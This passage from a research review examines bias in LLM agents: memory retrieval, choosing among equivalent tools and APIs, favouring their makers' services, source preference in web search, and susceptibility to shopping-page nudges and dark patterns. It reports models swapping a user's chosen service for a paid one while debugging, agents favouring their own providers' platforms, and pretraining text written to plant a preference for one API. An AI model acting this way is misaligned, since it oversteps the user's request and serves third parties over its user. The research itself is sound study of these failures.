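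Vigraham also tried to create a default solution by prescribing one in the prompt. Agents designing a task scheduler then discussed 10.5% of the trade-offs, down from 27.5%, and access to earlier work did not restore the share. Past work may therefore help agents break a habit from training without leading them to question an instruction.

A narrower discussion is not necessarily worse, since a team that inherits working code has less reason to debate the alternatives. Vigraham did not measure the quality of the designs. The proposed remedy is to run the task once without past work, then add past work only if the agents immediately settle on one solution. The trial run takes few resources, but the evidence for adding past work afterwards comes mostly from a single task.

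### Giving past failures extra weight

An agent that retrieves mostly successes learns which settings work but not where they stop working. Chergui and colleagues designed a shared memory to correct this and tested it with two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents in a simulated mobile network. One agent tries to save energy by reducing radio bandwidth, and the other tries to reduce delay by raising processor speed. They take turns proposing settings, check them in a simulated copy of the network, and aim to keep the delay under 10 milliseconds.

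The memory ranks each record by

S = α × similarity + β × e^(−θ × age) + δ × failure

where failure is 1 if the negotiation broke down or the agreed settings broke the delay limit, and 0 otherwise. The weights were α = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 1. With the stated θ of 5, the formula would wipe out the recency term after one round of negotiation. The published code divides the age by this factor instead, so the term halves about every 3.5 rounds.

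Over 30 rounds, the median energy saving was 12.5% for agents with no memory, 27.4% for agents with an ordinary memory and 38.3% for agents with the new memory. The ordinary memory retrieved 4.89 successes for each failure, compared with 0.91 for the new one. In a run of 50 rounds, the average age of retrieved records rose from 3.3 to 10.1 rounds.

Removing the bonus for failures from the score increased repeated violations and unresolved negotiations by 35%. When the recency term was removed, the agents adapted 28% more slowly to sudden changes in traffic, so some preference for recent records was useful in this network.

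The ratio of 4.89 does not by itself show a bias. If the agents succeeded in five rounds out of six, five successes per failure would be a representative sample, and a ratio of 0.91 would greatly overrepresent failures. That could still be useful, since failures show where the limit is. But a bonus of 1 equals the score for perfect similarity, so a failure that has nothing in common with the current situation can score the same as a perfectly matching success of the same age.

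A companion paper by Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025), *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management*, supplies the missing comparison. Its Retrieval Bias Index measures how far the mix of retrieved records departs from a representative one. The paper also calculates the failure bonus from a formula instead of tuning it by trial and error, and proves a limit on the harm that a skewed memory can do. The extra share of delay violations is at most

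√(B/2) + √(ε/2)

where B is the index and ε is the mismatch between the real network and its simulated copy. With a perfect copy and an index of 0.02, biased retrieval could add at most 10 percentage points.

In a more realistic simulation, the new memory had 12.7 times less bias on this index than a memory that favoured recent records. A good score is expected, since the method was built to reduce the index. Of six memory designs, the new memory also brought the agents closest to the settings that bargaining theory recommends. This is stronger evidence because the researchers had calculated those settings separately.

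A bonus can only help retrieve failures that are still in the store, so the method conflicts with the strict storage rule that worked so well for Xiong and colleagues, which saves only correct results. A store could instead keep failures and label them clearly, so that the agent treats them as warnings rather than examples to copy. One mode of Anti-Persistence already does something similar by turning failed attempts into advice about what to avoid.

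## Choosing among tools and services

The descriptions of an agent's tools come from whoever built them, often companies that charge for every call, whereas its memory store mostly holds text the agent produced. Suppose the outage agent can search the shop's logs through any of five services, all of which would return the same lines. The engineer has no reason to prefer one unless some are slower, more expensive or less reliable, but each of the five companies strongly wants the agent to call its own service.

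### From request to tool call

A marketplace may list thousands of tools, too many to describe in one context, so a program called a retriever first draws up a shortlist. It typically compares the meaning of the request with the meaning of each tool's description and keeps the closest matches. The program that runs the agent then copies each shortlisted tool's metadata (its name, description and the parameters, or inputs, it accepts) into the context. The model picks a tool and writes a call with values for the parameters. The model has no access to the tool's code, so before the first call it can judge the tool only by its metadata and what the model learned in training.

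A preference can enter at any of these steps. A tool described in the same words as most requests will be shortlisted more often than an equally good tool described in other words. The order in which the program lists the tools can favor some of them, and its standing instructions may mention one by name. The model's training text may have covered one brand more than the others. The record of earlier calls can also influence the next choice.

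Agents now access many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. Anyone can publish an MCP tool, and near-duplicates are common. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) examined the metadata of 367,174 MCP tools. They found 169 distinct records named "send_email", with 78 different sets of parameters.

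### Five tools for one job

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests how models choose among real APIs from the marketplace RapidAPI. The test has ten groups of five APIs that do the same job, such as translating text or forecasting the weather, and 100 requests per group that any of the five could handle. Each model saw each request five times, with the list rotated so that every API came first once. The models were given the five APIs directly, so the test can't detect bias in how a retriever shortlists them.

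To measure bias, they compared each model's choices with an even split, using the total variation distance:

δ = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − 1/K|

Here K is the number of tools and pᵢ is the share of calls that tool i receives. Suppose five tools receive shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. An even share is 0.2, so the first tool is off by 0.4 and the other four by 0.1 each. These gaps add up to 0.8, and the distance is half of that, 0.4, which means that 40% of the calls would have to go to a different tool to even out the shares. If one tool received every call, the distance would be 0.8. If a model chose at random, the distance would be about 0.04 over 500 runs, because random choices rarely split exactly evenly.

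Blankenstein and colleagues applied the formula to the APIs and again to the positions in the list, then averaged the two.

| Model | APIs | Positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
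| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

The separate API and position scores each measure the share of choices that would have to move, but their average does not, although the paper interprets it that way. A model that always called the same API would score 0.8 for APIs and 0 for positions, because the rotation puts that API in every position equally often. A model that always called the first tool would score 0 for APIs and 0.8 for positions. Both models would average 0.4, so GPT-4.1 mini's average of 0.377 is close to that of a model that always chooses the same API or the same position.

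Within a group of APIs, a strong preference for one API usually went with a weak preference for position, and vice versa. The rotation guarantees part of this trade-off, as the two rigid habits show. The rest suggests that models choose by list order when no API stands out. Shuffling the list spreads the advantage of coming first across all the tools, but it doesn't reduce a preference for a particular API. Several of the models also favoured the same APIs, so users who switch models may still get the same provider.

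### What drew the models to a tool

Blankenstein and colleagues recorded seven features of each of the 50 APIs, including its age, the length of its description and the number of promotional words. The best predictor of an API's share of calls was how closely its description matched the requests in meaning. The correlation was 0.41 for Qwen and 0.33 for Gemini, but only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, a correlation weak enough to be due to chance. Longer descriptions and promotional words made little difference.

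Together, the seven features explained between 14% (GPT-4.1 mini) and 39% (ToolLLaMA) of the variation in shares. These figures overstate how much the features explain. With 50 APIs, seven columns of random numbers would on average explain about 14% (7/49) of the variation, so the features may explain nothing for GPT-4.1 mini.

Changing the metadata gives more direct evidence. When the researchers replaced the descriptions of the tools and their parameters with random text, Gemini's shares moved by a distance of 0.45. Scrambling only the description of the most popular API moved them by 0.42. But an agent has good reason to avoid a tool with a meaningless description, so swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular APIs is a better test. That moved the shares by 0.34 on average, though the two APIs traded places in one group and almost nothing changed in another. Scrambling the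 names had smaller and less predictable effects.

Gemini spread its choices less evenly when all the descriptions were random, so it still chose some tools more often than others without meaningful descriptions. The scrambling left parts of the parameter lists intact, and these may have influenced its choices instead.

Blankenstein and colleagues tested whether training can create a preference by continuing the pretraining of a small model, Qwen3 8B, on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-detection API. Another model wrote the text as blog posts, how-to guides and release notes that repeatedly mentioned the API's name and description. Qwen chose the API in 0.6% of runs before this training, 12.2% after a third of it and 12.8% by the end.

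The training multiplied the API's share by about 20, but the share was still below the 20% it would have had in an even split. By the researchers' own measure, the extra exposure may have made the choices fairer, since the model had almost ignored the API before. The result is good evidence both that repeated mentions in training text can raise a tool's share and that they aren't the only thing that determines it. The comparison was with the same model before training, so it doesn't show how much the share would have changed after training on unrelated text.

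### Parameter names in newer models

The models in that test are old by now. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus in August and September 2026, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The tools in each list differed in only one field: the name of the server, the name of the tool, the description or the parameters. To separate the effect of that field from the effect of position, they fitted this model to the choices:

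P(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

For most fields, xᵢ is 1 if tool i has the more common version and 0 otherwise. For descriptions, xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the fuller version. β is the pull of the version marked 1, and γᵢ is the advantage of tool i's place in the list. As with Buchanan and Foster's investments, a strong enough preference can outweigh the advantage of an earlier place.

Parameters had the largest and most consistent effect in lists of three. The median size of β was 3.82, compared with 1.48 for server names. Tool names rarely mattered, but descriptions that also explained the parameters helped in most tests. In *BiasBusters*, scrambling only the parameters had the smallest effect. The two results may not conflict, because *BiasBusters* scrambled the parameters' descriptions, while Li and colleagues changed their names and arrangement.

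One example suggests why field names matter. When LLMs chose between two email tools, one tool's share fell to between 1% and 10% if its recipient field was named "recipient_id" instead of "to". With "receiver", its share stayed between 35% and 51%. The requests contained an email address, and "recipient_id" sounds like a field for an account number. Adding the same explanation of the field to both tools removed the drop. Avoiding the tool with the unclear field was therefore reasonable given the incomplete documentation, even though both tools would have worked.

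The effect of list order is harder to defend as an inference. When two tools for placing orders differed only in their names, all five models chose the first one in 92% to 100% of runs. When the request was to copy in a second person and only one tool had a field for that, every model chose that tool in every valid run, wherever it stood in the list. Position therefore seems to act mostly as a tie-breaker, which does the user no harm when the tools are the same. But when the tool with the extra field also used the name "recipient_id", three models chose it in only 53% to 67% of runs, although it was the only one that could fulfil the whole request.

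A clear description can make an agent much more likely to select a tool. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined 10,831 MCP servers and found wrong explanations of parameters in 3,449 and no description of the output in 3,093. Among servers with the same function, one whose description met their quality standard got 72% of the selections, compared with 20% in an even split. An agent that prefers the clear description is more likely to write a valid call, but it can't learn from the description how fast or reliable the server is. Providers can also manipulate their descriptions to attract calls.

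### Favouring a provider in code

An agent that writes software also chooses services for other people, because the program it leaves behind will keep calling them. In *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), seven models wrote code for 30 purposes, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting. The researchers measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every provider appears equally often and approaches 1 when one of many providers gets all the use. (The shares of 0.6 and four times 0.1 happen to give 0.4 on this measure too.)

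The median index value was 0.80. The index includes every provider that any model used for that purpose, so many rarely used providers raise it even if the models divide their choices fairly evenly among the leaders. For speech recognition, 98.6% of DeepSeek V2.5's programs used Google's services. Popularity explains only part of the pattern. In a market report that Zhang and colleagues cite, Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft had 23%, but in the models' code for cloud hosting, Amazon's share was above 30% and Microsoft's was 2%.

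The stronger evidence of error comes from tasks where the user had already chosen a service. A researcher asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-processing package, and the model rewrote it to use a paid Google service. The models replaced the user's service in 2% of more than 570,000 responses to requests to debug, translate or extend existing code. Some replacements may be sensible when translating code, since a package may not exist in the new programming language, but a user who asks for debugging hasn't asked to change services.

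Zhang and colleagues tested several instructions on a smaller set of prompts, many of which were known to trigger replacements. Telling the models to keep the specific service in the user's code lowered the average replacement rate from about 30% to 10%. Telling them to answer fairly and objectively instead raised it to about 44%. A model trying to be fair between providers might give no preference to the one the user chose, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

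These results don't show whether models favour the companies that made them. Testing that requires a better baseline than an even split, because models may all prefer a service that is popular or well documented. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared ten models from companies linked to a cloud or AI platform with three control models from companies without such links. If a Google model used Google's services in 60% of its programs and the controls did so in 45%, its excess would be 15 percentage points.

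Six of the ten models showed a significant excess when they wrote single pieces of code, with a maximum of 18.8 points. When the models worked as agents and built a project of ten files, the largest excess was 39.2 points. The first choice also tended to persist. In the strongest case, when the first file used the company's own platform, so did 90.3% of later files that did unrelated jobs. That figure alone doesn't show that the first choice caused the later ones, because a model that favours its own platform would often pick it again anyway. A developer may also prefer to use one provider throughout a project, but in that case the first choice deserves more attention because it settles many others.

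Some of this preference may come from the software around the model. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes 25 programming tasks in which an agent had to add a call to an AI model. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, used Anthropic's software library more than 80% of the time, and GPT-5.3 in Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. Without Claude Code, the same Claude model used Anthropic's library 22% of the time.

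Claude Code gives the model a list of "skills", including one for Anthropic's library, and the model cited that entry in its reasoning when it rejected OpenAI's library. The prompt in that run included invented benchmark figures favouring OpenAI, and the model wrote that they seemed designed to push it towards OpenAI. Its resistance was therefore partly justified, but suspicion of the figures can't explain the gap, because without Claude Code the model chose Anthropic's library even less often after reading the same figures. Catal and colleagues ran their agents in software that belongs to no model provider, so this kind of packaging can't account for everything they found.

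Agents also choose among other models when they delegate work. *DecisionBench* (2026) compares how often an agent delegated to its own company's models with the rate expected from the mix of available models. GPT-5.5 did so 3.65 times as often as expected, though in only 52 delegations. Anthropic's models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Google's models less often than expected. The expected rate treats all available models as equally good, so an agent that preferred stronger models would also appear biased if those models came from its own company.

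### Familiar and authoritative sources

The same question arises when an agent searches the web for a product, a hotel or a scientific paper. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a live search tool and 4,822 requests of this kind. A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing its source. The researchers then compared results from different websites that met the same requirements and appeared at the same place in the list, which removed the effect of search order.

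Every model favoured some sites and avoided others, and these were largely the same across models. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, a similar shop. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

To find out whether this led to worse choices, Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results in which one met exactly one more requirement than the other. When the better result came from a site the model avoided and the worse one from a site it preferred, the model chose the worse result 68% of the time at the median. It did so 2% of the time when the sites were the other way round, and 19% of the time with two sites for which there was no measured preference.

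The researchers identified the preferred sites from choices in the same searches, so the contrast may partly reflect differences in the listings. If a shop's listings had clearer text or better prices that the requirements didn't cover, the model would choose them more often, and the shop would count as preferred. To isolate the effect of the site's identity, the researchers swapped only the sites' names and addresses between two results. In shopping, the model was 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to choose the same product when it appeared under the preferred site's name. For hotels, the increase was 2.5 to 24 points.

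Authority can have a similar influence. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of news stories or research papers with equivalent content but different sources. It also used 3,855 real news events, each with one article from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models selected. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

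A source's name can be useful evidence because an agent can't check every claim in an article or every promise in a listing. Khan and colleagues found that models often used names with some discernment. In one test, a model preferred the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons on health research but only 19% of those on computer vision. Other results are harder to justify. Models gave different weight to a news outlet's age depending on whether the prompt stated the age in years or the founding date. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was identified by name and 53% of the time when it was identified by its X handle.

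Song and colleagues showed that training can teach models to use a shop's name as a shortcut when choosing products. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labelled with an invented shop. One shop supplied the better product in 80% of the training pairs. Afterwards, when both products met the user's requirements equally well, the models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time. With a 50:50 split in training, they chose it about half the time. Because the shop usually supplied the better product in training, favouring it would make sense when other facts were missing, but it makes less sense when the listings already contain everything the user asked about.

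Missing facts strengthened the preference. Some requests included a price limit, but neither listing gave a price. Adding the same acceptable price to both lowered the preferred site's share of choices by 28 percentage points in Tulu 3 and by 3 to 18 in the other four models. Telling the models that the web address had nothing to do with the price had almost no effect. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap worked better, but that claim may be false, so fetching the missing price is a sounder remedy for builders.

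### Whether choices should be even

Blankenstein and colleagues measure tool-selection bias as distance from an even split, which is right only if the tools are equally useful. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that services that accept the same requests can still differ in speed, rate limits, failures and answer quality. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study of how coding agents choose software libraries, rejects the even split as a baseline for similar reasons. The study will instead record how often agents choose the most frequently chosen library and whether that library is the same across agents and programming languages.

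Suppose five services succeed on 99%, 99%, 98%, 95% and 70% of calls. Splitting calls evenly among them gives a 92.2% success rate, while always using one of the best two gives 99%. A model that always called the first service would look extremely biased, even though its user would get the highest success rate available.

That doesn't justify the models' choices in *BiasBusters*, because they could learn little or nothing about reliability from the metadata. If their favourites were unrelated to quality, users would on average do as well as with an even split, but the risk would be more concentrated, with one user always getting the 99% service and another always the 70% one. The effect on providers would be larger, since a favourite can earn several times as much as an equally good rival. Whether an uneven split is a problem therefore depends partly on whose interests the test is meant to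 protect.

Blankenstein and colleagues propose a remedy in which a small model, Qwen3 14B, picks out all the suitable tools and the program then chooses one of them at random. They tested this filter on 1,000 requests with eight tools each, of which two to five were suitable. Almost every tool it kept could do the job (precision 0.996), and it kept about 89% of the suitable tools (recall 0.886). With the filter and the random choice, GPT-4.1 mini's average bias score fell from 0.380 to 0.094.

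The filter's main strength is its high precision, since it rarely lets through a tool that can't do the job. Recall matters for fairness, and it was lowest, at 0.77, when only two tools were suitable. The published figures imply that the filter kept just one of the two in 46% of those requests, so the random draw had no effect. If the filter tends to drop the same tool, the preference remains, but in the filter instead of the final choice.

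The lower bias score is also almost guaranteed, because it measures how evenly services are chosen and the method makes that choice even. A lower score doesn't show that users got better answers. The filter would correctly keep all five services above, and the random draw would then send a fifth of the calls to the one that fails 30% of the time.

Once an agent has a record of how its tools perform, it can replace the random draw with a comparison. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* scores each service by

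quality/(1 + delay/L)

where L is a reference time that sets how much waiting matters. Take one service with a quality of 0.9 and a delay of two seconds, and another with 0.6 and half a second. If L is four seconds, the better service wins by 0.60 to 0.53. If L is one second, the faster one wins by 0.40 to 0.30. A language model supplies the quality ratings, so its own preferences could come back in through them.

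Choosing at random is still a sensible way to break ties and to start collecting such a record, since there is no evidence about whether a service works until it is called. It suits separate requests better than long projects, where changing providers halfway causes problems of its own. The outage agent would try all five log services on routine searches, then rely on the fastest and most dependable one when customers can't pay.

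## Choosing on web pages designed to steer people

Companies write tool descriptions for models, but they design most web pages for people, often to influence what they choose. Suppose a customer of the online shop sends an agent to buy coffee and headphones. The shop has already ticked one brand of coffee and put a "best seller" badge on one pair of headphones, and every product has a rating.

The tick and the badge are nudges, design features that steer a choice without removing any options or changing their cost much. Whether an agent that follows a nudge is biased depends on what information the nudge provides, since a rating is evidence about quality but a ticked box may provide no information.

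### How a page reaches the model

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways an agent can observe a page: through a screenshot, the HTML (the code behind the page), or the accessibility tree, a shortened description that browsers produce for assistive software. Many agents combine or compress these before the model picks its next action, such as a click.

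The form in which an agent receives a page determines which nudges can reach it. For an agent that reads only text, a badge is another line next to the product's name, and a coloured background may not appear. Such an agent can also act on things a person couldn't reach. Ersoy and colleagues saw one agent click a "donate now" button behind several open pop-ups, although it had ignored the same advertisement when there were no pop-ups.

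Agents that read screenshots respond to background colour. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took saved pages from five sites, including Amazon and Booking.com, and changed only the styling of the first item. A coloured background raised the item's share of clicks by 11.7 percentage points on average. OpenAI's agent clicked it in 36.4% of runs on the original page and 49.6% with an orange background. Fonts and text colours had no consistent effect. Because the item was otherwise the same, the effect of background colour is a fairly clear bias, though three of the four models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

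Some of these effects remain when the pictures are removed. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), agents chose from a grid of eight products in random positions. When they received the same kind of product data as a plain text list, they still favoured certain positions.

### A game with hidden prizes

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) uses a game that psychologists developed for people. The player sees a table of baskets and prizes. Each prize is worth a known number of points, but the number of each prize in a basket is hidden, and the player usually gives up 2 points to reveal one cell. If prize A is worth 10 points and prize B 20, a basket with six As and four Bs is worth 6 × 10 + 4 × 20 = 140 points. A player who picks a basket at random earns 150 points on average, and the best possible strategy earns about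 184.

The researchers tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, with three kinds of nudge:

- A default offers the player one basket at the start, to accept or decline.
- A suggestion points to a basket ("Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!"), either at the start or after the player has chosen.
- Highlighting makes it cheaper to reveal the cells for one prize, at 1 point instead of 3.

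People ended up with the default basket in 88% of games when it was offered and 51% when it wasn't. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini always took the offer, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved much like people. People took an early suggestion 37% of the time, compared with 62% to 99% for the models. The effect of late suggestions varied more, and two models followed them less often than people did. With highlighting, most models were less likely than people to start with the cheaper prize, but when the highlighted prize was poor, all the models followed the highlighting more than people did.

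The default was the basket with the most prizes in total, so taking it was not a mistake. Four models each averaged exactly 179.54 points with it, which suggests that they accepted it every time without revealing any cells. People averaged 174.92. Highlighting is also a doubtful test of bias, because the highlighted cells had a lower price, which is a real reason to look at them.

The early suggestions are better evidence of a failure. The game chose the suggested basket at random and revealed its fullest cell, so the suggestion was true but made the basket look better than it probably was. GPT-4o earned 171 points without suggestions and no more than 159 with early ones, while people's earnings hardly changed.

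Asking the models to reason step by step barely changed how many cells most of them revealed. Showing them 12 games played by people brought GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3-mini closer to the human pattern in the default game, but moved Gemini 1.5 Pro further from it in the suggestion game. Neither method stopped the models from overreacting to nudges.

### Editing a shop's pages

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a more realistic shopping task than the basket game. A program intercepts each page from a shopping site and edits it before the agent reads it. The program can change a price or add a line under the product's name, such as "This product is a best seller!" The agent has two product pages open in separate tabs and must add the best product to the cart. It reads the HTML of the visible part of the page, without images.

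The experiment used 17 models, 50 pairs of products and ten nudges. In ordinary pairs, both ratings and prices could differ. The researchers repeated the test with pairs that had equal ratings, and again with pairs that had equal ratings and prices. Thirty people also did the task with the ordinary pairs.

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen. "Equal" means ratings and prices were the same.

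| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Nudge, equal | Seen first | Seen first, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 | −9.2 | −23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 | −2.0 | −47.4 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 | 16.7 | −5.1 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 | 13.4 | −4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 88.8 | 92.7 |
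| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested | 4.0 | not tested |

Cherep and colleagues describe the agents as strongly biased because they reacted much more than people did, but that description doesn't fit ratings and prices very well. An agent that knows nothing about the user's tastes has little else to base a choice on, and choosing the cheaper of two equally rated products is sensible. The human participants may have had their own tastes, which would make ratings and prices matter less to them.

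The size of a difference between products hardly mattered, which is the better reason for concern. Once one product was clearly cheaper, a larger discount had little further effect, and an extra point of rating rarely did much either. One pair of headphones in the study had a rating of 70% from two reviews. A small gap between ratings based on so few reviews is close to noise, so an agent should give it much less weight than a large gap based on hundreds of reviews.

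In other tests, agents paid too little attention to the same features. Allouah and colleagues showed them products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or better rated, so choosing the other was an error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed a 1% discount more than 63% of the time, although this error costs the user very little. Claude Sonnet 4 missed a rating advantage of 0.1 in 28.7% of trials.

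### Order and badges

Viewing order is the clearest test of whether models respond to uninformative features. When ratings and prices were equal, it significantly affected the choices of 13 of the 17 models, and 12 of those 13 preferred the product they saw second. This may be because the agent usually finishes its comparison on the second product's page, so buying that product saves a step, and its instructions warn against unnecessary actions.

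In the ordinary pairs, only four models showed a significant order effect. So for most models, order mainly matters when the options are close, much as it did with near-identical tools. GPT-4.1 Nano is a serious exception, because it nearly always chose the first product regardless of ratings and prices.

When a page showed eight products, position had large effects on which one agents chose, even when the products' other features varied. Allouah and colleagues estimated that if all eight products were otherwise identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product about 27% of the time when it was second in the top row and 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner. The effect largely remained when the researchers told the agents to ignore position. That makes the preference hard to defend as an inference about quality, although without that instruction an agent could reasonably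 expect a shop to put its better products near the top.

Badges and persuasive lines vary in how much useful information they give the agent. "Free shipping" and "cannot be returned" are facts about the deal, and an expert's recommendation is evidence of quality, but "Limited edition" is almost no evidence of quality. In the experiments by Cherep and colleagues, the line with the strongest effect named the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" came next. When ratings and prices were equal, it raised the chance of selection by 58 percentage points for goods like cheese and by 49 for goods like projectors, even though few buyers have a use for a second projector.

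All ten lines, including the nearly empty ones, had a significant average effect when ratings and prices were equal. Uninformative text therefore still influences the agent under the stricter comparison, but most strongly when the agent has little else to choose by. For the ordinary pairs, the average effect of a nudge on GPT-5 and o3 was close to its effect on people.

The agents in Allouah and colleagues' experiment also responded differently to different badges. An "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 7.9% and 8.9% in the three models tested. An agent has some reason to trust an endorsement more than an advertisement, although the researchers assigned both at random.

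### Whether reasoning protects against a nudge

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested their prediction that more reasoning would weaken automatic nudges and strengthen reflective ones. They expected this because an automatic nudge, such as a pre-selected product, works without any thought about its content, whereas a reflective nudge, such as a statement about other customers, works only if the decision-maker takes in the information.

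The study ran 3,600 agents in a simulated grocery shop, using six models with reasoning switched off or set to high. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, such as coffee and pasta. The shop pre-selected one product in each pair, labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction, or did neither. Half the agents in each group saw the nudge on one set of products and half on the other, so if the nudge had no effect, agents would choose the nudged product 50% of the time.

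*Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) later adapted the experiment for three decision models. These models are faster and cheaper than LLMs because they pick from a list of options without generating text. The table combines the two studies.

| Agent | Chose the pre-selected product | Chose the labelled product |
|---|---|---|
| Six LLMs, reasoning off | 92% | 96% |
| Six LLMs, high reasoning | 86% | 98% |
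| Jev | 99.9% | 82% |
| Decision-1 | 97.5% | 75% |
| d1 | 99.4% | 96% |

Both predictions came true on average, but the changes were small and uneven. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash went from choosing the pre-selected product 84% of the time to 48%, so the default no longer affected its choices. That 36-point fall alone lowers the six-model average by six points, which is about the whole difference in the table. The default's effect fell mostly in the larger models, while the label's effect rose mainly in smaller ones, such as GPT-5.4 mini, which went from 91% to 99%.

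The increase is also hard to count as a bias, because the label that Halimeh and colleagues call social influence makes a claim about customer satisfaction, which is evidence of quality, much like a rating. An agent with no instructions about taste has good reason to follow it, and reasoning may help it do so more consistently. A better test of social influence would use a claim for which other people's choices are not evidence, or tell the agent that the shop had placed the labels at random.

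Pre-selection is a better example of an uninformative feature, but even here the harm is unclear. Without a nudge, the design guarantees a result near 50%, whether a model has strong preferences or none. The combined figures therefore don't show whether a model kept the ticked pasta because it had no preference, which does no harm, or whether the tick overrode its preference for the other one.

Kaltenpoth and colleagues take the decision models' strong response to defaults as a sign of automatic processing. A simpler explanation may be that a default saves the agent a step. Without one, the agent has to select a product in each category before it can move on to the next. The two studies also used slightly different software and instructions, so the comparison between LLMs and decision models is only suggestive.

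### Nudges that help

A nudge can improve a decision if it directs the agent to the right facts. In another version of the basket game, Cherep and colleagues revealed six cells for free at the start. They always chose three at random. They chose the other three either at random, because those cells had the most extreme values, or because a mathematical model of human choice predicted those cells would help the player most.

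People earned 162.7 points with the random cells, 169.8 with the extreme ones and 174.5 with the chosen ones. Four of the eight models improved in the same order, and o3-mini reached 180.2. Every version revealed the same number of cells, so the gain came from which ones the player saw. The method was built around human limits, but it also helped some models without being fitted to them.

Defaults helped too. GPT-4o mini earned 180 points when it could accept a default and 143 when it couldn't, partly because it spent so many points revealing cells. But in both cases the designers knew what was in the baskets and wanted the player to do well. A shop knows its products, but it may not know what the customer values, and it may earn more from a worse choice.

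### Telling the agent what matters

If the user states no preferences, the agent has to supply its own. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), agents given no preferences chose headphones cheaper than about 90% of those available. That suits someone on a tight budget but not someone who wants good sound.

Cherep and colleagues tested one-sentence user profiles in their shopping experiments. The sentence "The user doesn't trust recommendations from experts" nearly eliminated the effect of the nudge. Telling the agent that the user highly valued such recommendations made it follow the nudge almost every time. The stated preference often outweighed every other consideration. A user who mentions a tight budget might therefore get the cheapest product even when a slightly more expensive one is much better. Stating a limit and a trade-off, such as "under $60, but pay more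 for a clearly better rating", might avoid this, though the experiments didn't test such instructions.

Allouah and colleagues also found that telling agents what to prioritise worked better than warning them about a bias. Telling agents to ignore position made little difference, but telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge. Some position bias remained even then.

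Instructions are even less effective against dark patterns, which are designs meant to deceive or pressure the user, such as a shop adding a warranty to the basket unasked. Ersoy and colleagues found that agents fell for a single dark pattern 41% of the time on average. The agents that completed the most tasks were also the most vulnerable, while weaker agents often avoided the dark pattern only because they got stuck before reaching it. Detailed instructions on avoiding a particular pattern lowered the rate by about 32%, to 43% in the scenarios used for that test. Such instructions also require the user to know about the pattern in advance.

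Builders could instead use a program to change the page before the model reads it, as the shopping experiments do. The program could clear pre-selected boxes and shuffle equivalent products, so builders wouldn't have to rely on the model to ignore uninformative defaults and product order. It should leave ratings, prices and return conditions alone, because the agent needs those to choose well.
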